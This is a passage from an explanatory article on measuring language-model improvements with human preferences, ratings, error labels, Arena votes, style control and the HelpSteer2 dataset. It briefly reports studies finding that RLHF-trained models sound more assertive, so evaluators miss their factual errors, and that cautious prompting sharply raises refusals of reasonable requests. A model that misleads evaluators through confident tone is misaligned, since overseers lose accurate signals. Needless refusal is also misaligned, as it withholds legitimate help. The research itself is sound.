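It also matters who sets the amounts. The impossibility proof concerns the preferences of a single developer, but the amounts come from people earning about $15 an hour who have no stake in someone else's medical question. Asking for amounts makes judgements more informative, but it doesn't make the labellers more expert, and a labeller who doesn't notice the error will put no price on it.

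Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often chose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other. Whitfill and Slocum's form prevents such reversals because labellers rank the answers before pricing the difference, though asking for a price may still change which features they attend to. There is little evidence on reliability. Only one labeller judged each training example, and on a small separate set the researchers found "congruence" of about 67%, without defining the term. If congruence means choosing the same answer, it doesn't measure whether labellers would have named similar amounts, and it is a little below the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers also earned bonuses for congruence, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

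### Whether the amounts carry information

Whitfill and Slocum give one randomly chosen example each of a high and a low price. The low price, 0.13, is for the difference between two acceptable explanations of the phrase "nuclear family", where the preferred one is more formal and informative. The high price, 6.34, is for the difference between a full answer about data structures and an answer that reads only "#NAME?". Both prices are sensible, but "#NAME?" is the error a spreadsheet shows when it tries to read text as a formula, so the answer was probably damaged in handling and may not reflect anything a model wrote.

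The main check on the labels compares two ways of training a language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal version instead minimises

(score of preferred answer − score of other answer − stated amount)²

Both methods implicitly score answers, so the researchers could compare the score gaps with the amounts annotators stated on held-out pairs. The squared error was 55.92% lower for cardinal DPO than for the other method. They reason that the two errors would have been similar if the amounts were only noise.

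That doesn't follow, because only one of the methods was trained to predict amounts. Suppose every improvement were worth exactly 1, so that the amounts added no information beyond the choices. Cardinal DPO would learn to predict a gap of 1 and make no error. Ordinary DPO's training doesn't hold the gap at 1, and if it produced a gap of 2, its squared error would be 1 for every pair. The researchers matched the overall spread of the amounts to the spread of Bradley–Terry scores, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it. A fairer test would compare how well each method ranks unseen improvements from small to large.

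They also point out that the amounts form a more peaked distribution than the logistic curve behind the Bradley–Terry formula. This is not evidence against the formula, because the curve describes the randomness in people's choices between one pair of answers, not how differences in quality are spread across thousands of pairs.

### Results from the tuned models

The most direct test of the theory used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. Labellers gave a preference and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that cardinal DPO was right in 32 of these, ordinary DPO was right in 4, and labellers were indifferent in the other 12.

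This is good evidence that the amounts predict overall verdicts better than a record of wins does. However, it mainly tests whether people's prices and verdicts are consistent, and people could be consistently wrong about quality. The researchers also tried several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Ignoring the amounts still led to the right model in 83.3% of cases.

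In a second experiment, a reward model replaced the human labellers. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference between the reward model's scores for each pair of answers, while ordinary DPO received only which answer scored higher. Cardinal DPO's gain in average score was about 50% larger, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. The reward model also graded the final answers, so this result shows how much it could help to know the size of each difference perfectly, whereas real labellers would give much noisier estimates.

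The third experiment used the labellers' amounts and ordinary chatbot training.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

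Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated importance and sorted the pairs into substance and style. The results fit the theory, since cardinal DPO gets no more pairs right than ordinary DPO but does better on those that matter. Discouragingly, both methods score below the 50% expected from chance on differences of substance. The style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, which suggests that this row may rest on very few pairs.

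The results also depend heavily on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With the loosest of three settings, cardinal DPO scored 75.6% on the amount-weighted measure and ordinary DPO scored 47.2%. With the tightest, cardinal DPO scored 28.2% and ordinary DPO 22.8%. Cardinal DPO never scored lower than ordinary DPO, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size is very uncertain.

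Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as winning almost 55% more battles, which is a rise of 2.1 percentage points. On 500 prompts, the benchmark's original size, that would be about ten extra wins, and the difference would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. A bigger problem is that Arena-Hard is a pairwise test that reports a win rate, so by Whitfill and Slocum's own argument it cannot establish which model is better. Their theory predicts larger wins rather than more of them, and Arena-Hard was not designed to show that.

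### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, defend the opposite position, that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can justify. They set two requirements. When there is one prompt and each model has one answer to it, a model's score must rise with the chance that people prefer its answer. And when there are many prompts and answers, each must count in proportion to how often it occurs. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a score meets both requirements only if it has the form

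score = average of h(P(model's answer preferred))

The average covers the prompts and both models' answers, and h can be any increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h stretch some differences in probability and shrink others. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, one choice of h makes the score equal to the difference in average reward.

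This result is compatible with the impossibility proof. Zhang and Ranganath limit their claim to what can be learned from preference data alone, and the example of the two imaginary developers shows what such data lack. If people are equally unanimous about all three prompts in the medical example, no choice of h will put model A ahead, because h assigns equal probabilities the same value. Anyone who wants the medical error to count for more needs information from outside the comparisons, and the practical disagreement is about where to get it.

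One way to account for how much an improvement is worth is through the choice of prompts, which Zhang and Ranganath leave to the evaluator. A developer who thinks medical questions matter 500 times as much as others can give them 500 times the weight. This requires no extra work from labellers and leaves the decision with the developer, whose preferences the proof is about. It would also distinguish the two imaginary developers, who differ only in how they weigh prompts. But a prompt's weight applies to every difference between answers to it, so a misplaced comma in a correct medical answer would count as much as a wrong dose. To tell these apart, someone has to judge the answers, whether by putting a price on the difference, grading the strength of the preference or marking the error.

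Win rate also limits the influence of any one judgement. Suppose an update improves 999 answers in every 1,000 by 0.2 and makes the remaining one worse by 100. The average gain is about 0.1 per answer. A test of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of the bad answers, in which case the average gain appears to be 0.2. With one bad answer it is roughly zero, and with two it is a loss of 0.2. The result depends almost entirely on how many bad answers the test happens to include, and a labeller who typed 100 instead of 10 could change it too. The win rate would stay close to 100% in all three cases, but only because it ignores the size of the failure. A developer worried about rare disasters would do better to search for them than to rely on either measure.

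Some of the loss that Whitfill and Slocum attribute to ordinal data may also come from how developers use it. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning, which looks for a model that no permitted rival can beat more than half the time, achieves the best worst-case guarantee in their setting. Standard RLHF, which fits a single set of Bradley–Terry scores to everyone's choices, can do far worse with the same comparisons.

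### How often the sizes change the verdict

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare direct check of what is lost by ignoring the size of an improvement. Its method chooses among several candidate answers and favours those on which people's ratings vary less. Five people rated each answer, and the researchers compared the chosen answers with a baseline in two ways. They averaged the differences in ratings, then converted each person's two ratings into a win, a tie or a loss and averaged those. The table gives the number of prompts on which one version of the method beat, tied with and lost to the baseline.

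| | By average rating | By wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 prompts | 259, 166, 75 | 249, 173, 78 |
| The 100 with most disagreement | 36, 53, 11 | 34, 50, 16 |

The two scores give the same overall result, but their rankings of prompts by improvement match less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.665 across all prompts and 0.764 on those with the most disagreement.

Nobody in this check chose between two answers directly, so it cannot show whether people judge differently when they compare. That helps here, because the only thing that changed was whether the sizes counted. But the test was mild, because on a scale of about ten points a single error can outweigh a one-point improvement by at most about ten to one, while the medical error outweighed the spelling fix by 500 to one.

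A developer doesn't need annotators to value every comparison to check whether the sizes of the wins and losses would change the verdict. An update that wins 70 comparisons and loses 30 is worse overall only if its average loss is more than about 2.3 times as large as its average win (70 / 30). Rough estimates for a sample of the wins and a sample of the losses will often be enough to show whether the ratio exceeds that threshold, provided the losses do not include a rare disaster that the sample misses.

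## Overall judgements against lists of specific errors

Asking people what an improvement is worth shows how much they value it, but not what was wrong with the worse answer. Error labels record this by marking specific faults from a list. A developer can compare the labels with overall scores for the same answers to find which faults lower the scores, or count them separately to see whether an updated model makes fewer mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did both in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They found that factual errors had little effect on overall scores, and that the people marking errors missed most of these factual errors, especially in confident answers.

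### What lowers an overall score

Their list covers ten types of error. An answer may be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, irrelevant or factually wrong. It may refuse a reasonable request, ignore instructions about format or length, contradict itself, misstate information from the request, or exceed a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call.

The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models and from human writers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and a separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. The researchers used Lasso regression, a method that drops weak effects, to estimate how many points a text lost for each type of error. Six of the ten types lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request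 lowered it much less. A model could therefore receive a higher overall score after an update that made it refuse less often but make more things up.

The four errors that carried no weight were also the rarest, and Lasso could hardly have detected their effect because, in its usual form, it penalises rare errors more heavily. With the setting the researchers chose, an error found in 1% of texts would have to lower the score by about a full point to receive any weight. Crowdworkers marked only 0.3% of texts as harmful, so harmfulness would get no weight even if every harmful text received the lowest possible score. The result therefore doesn't show that people tolerate harmful answers. But rarity can't explain the low weight on factual errors, which crowdworkers marked in 6.0% of texts, compared with 1.9% for refusals.

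Unreliable labels might explain why factual errors appeared to have little effect on overall scores. Crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals), and a regression on unreliable labels understates the effect of the error. If 20% of texts contained a factual error, and labellers marked 4% of texts but were right about only half of those, the estimated effect would be about a third of the true one. So the people giving overall scores may not have minded factual errors much or may not have noticed them, or the labels may have been on the wrong texts.

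People's overall impression of a text also affects which specific errors they mark. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed people a text that the same model had written for a different request. People scored these mismatched texts below the model's response to the actual request more than 97% of the time. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither fault depends on the request. Marking errors also affected overall scores. When people filled in the error list first, their overall scores followed the listed errors more closely. A developer who wants to know what people value without prompting should therefore have separate groups give overall scores and mark errors, as the researchers did.

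### Missed errors in confident answers

For a second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 answers. They gave the models a hidden instruction to respond cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, and generated a fifth set of answers without one. Crowdworkers marked errors as before. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

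| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated request: crowdworkers | Misstated request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

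Crowdworkers marked factual errors less than a third as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive answers. A developer who used the crowdworkers' labels to compare a cautious model with an assertive update would have concluded that the update was more accurate, when it was probably less accurate.

The researchers' percentages match 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance in samples this small. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, which may have biased their checks. There is better evidence that the gap between crowdworkers and researchers grew, from about 5 percentage points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones, a change of roughly two standard errors. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims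 that could be wrong.

Crowdworkers missed factual errors in assertive answers, but also faults that take no research to spot, such as repetition. They marked repetition in 1.2% of these answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Crowdworkers may have skipped the effort of checking facts when an answer sounded confident, but that would not explain why they missed repetition.

Overall scores were higher for answers that people rated as more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may come across as assertive, so the correlation doesn't show which causes which. The only model in the experiment trained with full RLHF, Llama 2 13B Chat, was more assertive than the others at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Later experiments tested more directly whether such training misleads evaluators.

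### Accuracy and length in Arena votes

The crowdworkers judged answers to other people's requests. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask their own questions, so they may care more about whether the answers are right. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated what influenced 115,396 English-language Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. The language model GLM 5.2 scored each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers also recorded the answer's length, formatting and tone. Their formula gives each answer a value based on these features and on which model wrote it. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' values determines each one's chance of winning.

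For an average voter, scoring 10 rather than 7 raises an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.29, so it beats an otherwise similar answer about 57% of the time. An extra standard deviation of length raises the log-odds by 0.39, for a win rate of about 60%. The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, and the spread they report suggests that one standard deviation makes an answer roughly three times as long. By these estimates, a slightly flawed answer (scored 7) would win a little more than half of its comparisons with a flawless one (scored 10) a third as long.

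Accuracy still had a larger effect on votes than any other feature, including length. The scoring guide allowed a 7 for an answer with a minor error or an unsupported claim, and accuracy matters much more when the errors are more serious. The published estimates imply that a perfect answer beats one scored 5 about 62% of the time, one scored 3 about 79% and one scored 1 about 95%.

The 57% may also be too low, because noise in the accuracy scores makes accuracy look less important than it is. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample, it moved more than half of the middling scores (4 to 6) into a higher or lower band.

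At equal accuracy, assertive wording made an answer very slightly less likely to win. This is compatible with the crowdworkers' missed errors, because Fradkin and colleagues' formula can't show whether voters overlook more errors when an answer sounds confident. In the formula, the importance of accuracy can vary with the prompt and the voter but not with the answer's tone.

Averages can also obscure disagreement about style. For an average voter, an answer with a table beats the same answer without one 54% of the time, yet an estimated 42% of voters prefer no table. Voters are also split on emoji, which 46% dislike, but they agree more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers. The researchers treated every vote as independent, so some of the apparent differences between voters may come from the same person wanting different things at different times.

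### Formatting, length and vocabulary in French votes

The French government runs a comparison site, compar:IA, where visitors can vote on a whole conversation or react to single messages. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), who describe the site in *compar:IA*, warn that longer or more confident answers may win even when the information in both is about equally good. They add that some voters may not read both answers carefully.

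Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, examined how presentation relates to 137,293 decisive French votes, with 116 models in the main analysis. They used a method called style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had introduced on Arena in 2024. It adds the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

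P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g1 × d1 + g2 × d2 + …))

Here a and b are the scores of the two models. Each d is the difference between their answers in one feature, such as length or bold text, and each g measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. A model's adjusted score is its score after the formula accounts for style.

The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

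| Feature | Adjusted for other formatting | Also adjusted for length and language |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | +16.8% |

These effects are modest for any single vote. Between two evenly matched models, 11% higher odds mean winning 52.6% of votes instead of 50%. Vocabulary variety here is the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words. It hardly depends on answer length, but technical terms can raise it, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better writing.

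The effects of individual features are hard to separate because long answers also tend to have more bold text and lists. Headers raised the odds by 22.3% when the researchers considered them alone, but by only 6.8% after they included everything else. Bold text raised the odds by 15.8% when people voted after one question and by 3.1% when they voted after several, while the effect of vocabulary barely changed. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

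Small effects on single votes can still change a ranking a lot. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that removing the influence of style brings the ranking closer to tests of capability, as it should if style were only a distraction. On 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with capability. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the correlation on all seven capability measures, but each difference could be due to chance, and the measures overlap too much to count as seven separate pieces of evidence. *RSI Arena* found much the same with ten models, where benchmark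 results had a correlation of 0.73 with raw human ratings and 0.72 with adjusted ones.

### Bias to remove or part of quality

These results fit two explanations. Voters may choose the answer that looks more thorough regardless of its content, in which case style control removes a bias. Or the longer, better-organised answer may be more useful, and style control then understates the model's quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. For instance, a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

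The French votes offer some support for the idea that formatting can be useful. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on coding requests but lowered them by 6.1% on writing tasks. Bold text helped with advice and summaries but had no clear effect on translations, where there is little reason to emphasise anything. Voters drawn to formatting for its own sake would presumably reward it on every kind of task. However, Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keywords and never validated the method, so these results are only suggestive.

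*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a small, direct test of the effect of formatting. Two people compared 30 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair had the same content, but one used headings, bold text or similar formatting and the other was in plain prose. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, which is too close to 50% to show a preference in such a small sample. Four of five LLM judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Formatting alone may therefore be a larger problem for developers who use LLM judges than for those who ask people.

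The adjustment also depends on what its designers count as style. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the original features, which were length, headers, bold text and lists. A cheerful tone may be irrelevant to someone debugging a program, but it may be part of what makes an answer good for someone who has just failed an exam.

### Comparing an update with its predecessor

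Suppose an update wins 60% of votes against the previous version, and its answers are about three times as long. By Fradkin and colleagues' estimate, the extra length alone would produce a 60% win rate, so the adjusted win rate is 50%. If the extra text is padding, the update is no better than the old version. If it consists of steps that users needed, the update is better, and the adjustment has removed the improvement from the score. The votes are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is true, however they are adjusted.

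Style control estimates how people would vote if both versions wrote answers of similar length and format. It can show whether a win depends on style, but it doesn't predict which version users will prefer in practice. In *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA Instruct and a rival trained by GPT-6 Astra had almost equal ratings after style control, but in a late round that included direct comparisons between them, people chose NVIDIA Instruct 39 times and its rival 18 times.

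Even this limited estimate requires some overlap in style. If every answer from the update is three times as long as the old one, there are no votes on answers of equal length, and the formula has to extrapolate. A developer could estimate the effect of length from other votes, but that effect isn't stable. Li and colleagues found that length mattered most on Arena, while bold text had a larger effect than length in the French votes. In *RSI Arena*, the estimated weight on length more than doubled between two rounds held weeks apart, from 0.17 to 0.39, though both estimates were uncertain.

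Those two rounds tested ten real updates. AI agents had each tuned a model from the same starting point. After people compared the results, each agent received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. After controlling for style, eight of the ten models had moved closer in rating to NVIDIA Instruct, the unchanged reference. The median gain was 28 rating points, which would raise a 50% win rate to 54%.

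Length probably explains part of the largest gain. The typical answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's adjusted rating rose by 172 points relative to the reference. The adjustment is meant to remove the effect of length, but it assumes that this effect is the same for every answer, and some very short answers may have left out what the user asked for. Another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed almost the same length, so its improvement must have come from something else.

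The adjusted gains were also not clearly related to changes in benchmark scores (correlation −0.19), although ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relation. A style-adjusted win is therefore not evidence that the updated model is more capable or makes fewer factual errors.

To measure factual errors, a developer still needs error labels and an estimate of what share of errors the labellers miss in each version. The developer can estimate this share by planting known mistakes in some of the answers. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, used deliberately flawed answers to study human and LLM judges. Suppose labellers catch 60% of the planted errors in the old version's cautious answers but only 10% in the update's confident ones. If they mark factual errors in 6% of the old version's ordinary answers and 2% of the update's, the true rates are about 10% for the old version and 20%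 for the update. This correction assumes that labellers rarely mark a correct answer as wrong, and that the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the model's own.

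## HelpSteer2: ratings and preferences collected for the same answers

A developer can collect more information from the start by asking the same people for several kinds of judgement about each answer. The chip maker NVIDIA did this for HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training reward models. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ratings in June, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added preferences and written reasons in October. Because both kinds of label covered the same answers, the second paper could compare reward models trained on ratings with those trained on preferences more fairly than the Alpaca experiment did.

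### One pair of answers under the instructions

HelpSteer2 contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and most of the answers came from NVIDIA's own models. Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall judgement. Complexity and verbosity only describe the answer, so a high score on either is neither good nor bad.

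One example in the guidelines is a paragraph about a pop song, with the question of whether it contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?" NVIDIA rated two answers as follows.

| Attribute | "No" | "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 2 |

After rating both answers, annotators chose one as slightly better, better or much better, and could not choose a tie. They had to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. By these rules, annotators should prefer "No", but it is unclear how strongly. "Slightly better" was only for answers that followed the instructions equally well, so an annotator who thinks the full sentence ignores the request for a yes or no must pick a stronger label. Annotators then explained their choice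 in their own words, averaging about four sentences.

The ratings show that both answers are correct and that the longer one is still "mostly helpful", but not why it lost a point. The preference shows which answer won and by how much, but not that both are good. The annotator could mention the ignored format in the written reason, but a developer would have to sort thousands of such reasons before averaging them.

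Suppose an updated model answers every question like this with a full sentence instead of "No". It loses every comparison with the old model, and its average helpfulness falls from 4 to 3. If a rating of 3 counts as acceptable, its acceptability rate stays at 100%.

The instructions can also create a win for an update that only shortens answers. When annotators saw no other difference between two answers, they had to slightly prefer the shorter one. If an update makes answers slightly shorter but no better, annotators who follow this rule will all prefer them, giving the update a 100% win rate with perfect agreement. The rule counteracts the usual preference for longer answers, but a slight preference collected under it is not evidence of better content.

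### When neither answer is valid

Another example asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct time is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on daylight saving. An ordinary comparison would force annotators to pick one of the wrong answers. NVIDIA's annotators could instead choose "neither response is valid", though only for serious failures.

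Like the "both are bad" vote in Chatbot Arena, this option restores some of the absolute information that a comparison lacks, because it shows when even the better answer is not good enough. Suppose an update wins a share w of the pairs and loses a share l, and annotators mark the rest as invalid. If the winning answer in each other pair is good enough, then

w ≤ update's acceptability rate ≤ w + l

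In the 100-answer example from the start, both versions failed on ten prompts, which annotators would mark as invalid. If the ten pairs of identical acceptable answers split evenly, the update would win 75 pairs and lose 15. Its acceptability rate would therefore lie between 75% and 90%, and the old version's between 15% and 90%. These ranges contain the true rates, 80% for the update and 90% for the old version, but they overlap, so they don't show that the update is worse. The invalid option doesn't flag the ten answers that the update made unacceptable, because the old answers to those prompts were acceptable. Separate helpfulness ratings would identify them.

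Wang and colleagues excluded the invalid votes from the released preferences. This makes sense for training, which needs a preferred answer, but a developer comparing two versions of a model should report how often neither gives a usable answer.

### Annotators, outliers and agreement

NVIDIA hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through the data company Scale AI. The annotators were not expected to know programming or languages other than English, so the researchers removed coding and non-English prompts. A test built this way could not detect whether an update had made a model worse at coding or at other languages.

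At least three people rated each answer, and two more people rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Each annotator rated both answers to a prompt, one after the other. This avoids a problem in the Alpaca experiment, where a strict person might have rated one answer and a lenient person the other. However, the second rating is not fully independent, because the annotator has just read the other answer.

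Agreement was poor at first. The table gives weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final data | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

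Some of the improvement came from clearer instructions, for example on how to rate an answer when the request is unclear. Much of the rest came from discarding ratings. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most, and Scale AI removed annotators who often disagreed with others. The final step dropped prompts on which the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. In all, about half of the annotations were left out of the dataset. Coherence has a low kappa partly because nearly every answer was coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little variation for annotators to agree about.

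The researchers treated preferences similarly, coding them from −3 to 3, averaging the three most similar votes and rounding to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three votes were more than two points apart, and then the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second.

The filtered figures are very little help in judging how reliable the annotators were. Suppose three people choose among the six strengths at random. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 have votes no more than two points apart and pass the filter, and the weighted kappa of those votes is about 0.8. The raw 0.489 is a better guide to how often two annotators would agree about an update. It is also reassuring that the filter removed only 10% of the real pairs, since it would have removed 72% if three people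 had voted at random.

The filter can't remove anything with five valid votes, because at least three people must favour the same answer and votes for the same answer are never more than two points apart. A three-to-two split can therefore look like a consensus in the dataset.

Discarding outliers also assumes that the annotator who disagrees is wrong. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most factual errors in confident answers. If three of four annotators overlook a false statement and the fourth checks it, this procedure may remove the only correct judgement. Discarding outliers may still be worthwhile for training, since Wang and colleagues found that their best reward model became less accurate when they kept the noisier pairs. A test of an update should keep the disputed pairs and report them separately, because an update that divides people is different from one that most people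 like.

Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or annotators may favour the answer they read last. If reading order is the cause, an updated model whose answers always appeared second would win about 53% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, even if it were no better than the original. Showing the two models' answers in random order removes this advantage.

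### Closer agreement between ratings and preferences

In the Alpaca experiment, ratings and comparisons were barely related. In HelpSteer2, the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlates at 0.90 with the preference between them. The published shares imply that either the ratings or the preference, but not both, show a tie in about 20% of pairs, compared with 45% for Alpaca.

However, the same people gave both labels in one sitting, so some of this agreement comes from people being consistent with what they had just written. The filtering will also have raised the agreement. The result doesn't show that separate groups of raters and comparers would agree this well.

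When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so ratings alone would miss many of the small improvements from an update.

### Regression against Bradley–Terry

A reward model can learn from ratings by regression, which means predicting the rating itself. Training reduces the squared error:

loss = (predicted rating − human rating)²

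A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from preferences instead. If d is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), the ordinary loss is

loss = −log σ(d)

This ignores the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of including it, with m equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

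scaled loss = −m × log σ(d)

The margin version pushes the two scores further apart when the preference is stronger. The researchers introduced the scaled version, which has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. The table gives the loss for a pair labelled "much better".

| Model's score gap (d) | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
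| 1 (correct) | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 (wrong) | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss is fairly high even when the model scores the right answer 1 point higher, while the scaled loss is large mainly for bad mistakes. Both are crude substitutes for asking how much an improvement is worth, because "much better" is the strongest label available and covers every large difference, from a missed instruction to dangerous advice.

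All the reward models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The researchers tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the reward model should score the better one higher. These are the overall scores as of October 2024.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
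| Bradley–Terry, ordinary | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then ordinary Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin Bradley–Terry | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best regression and Bradley–Terry models did about equally well, scoring 93.0 and 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether training uses all the information in them. Combining the two approaches worked best. They trained a model on helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on preferences with the scaled loss. The extrapolation step extended the change in the model's weights from that second stage to 1.52 times its size.

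With about 3,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, so 93.0 and 92.7 are effectively equal, and the gain from 93.0 to 93.7 is uncertain. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model and to pick 1.52 from more than 20 candidates. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the winner's score, as it did in Chatbot Arena. In addition, 42 training prompts shared a string of at least seven words with test prompts. Without them, the combined model scored 93.3 instead of 93.7.

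There is better evidence that preferences contain information the ratings lack. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences by treating the answer rated more helpful as the winner, then used these in the second stage. The score was 92.9, no better than regression alone. They also tuned a chatbot on the real preferences and another on the converted ratings, using DPO, which needs no separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers with a correction for length, the chatbot trained on real preferences scored 40.4% in October 2024 and the one trained on converted ratings scored 32.6%. The gap is more than three standard errors. But AlpacaEval is a pairwise test, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that such tests favour models trained on comparisons.

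Written reasons were less useful for training. A model trained to write a justification before naming the winner scored 88.1 on RewardBench in October 2024, while one trained only to name the winner scored 90.0. The reasons may still help people understand a result. A language model classified 61.4% of them as discussing correctness and 5.9% as discussing qualities such as friendliness or humour. Tone may have had more influence than these figures suggest, because the guidelines told annotators which reasons should count, and people may not notice when an answer's friendliness affects their choice.

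A later comparison favoured ratings more strongly. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained regression and Bradley–Terry reward models from many smaller starting models. The regression models did much better, though the gap was smaller with stronger starting models. The Bradley–Terry models apparently learned only which answer won, and that version also did worst in NVIDIA's test.

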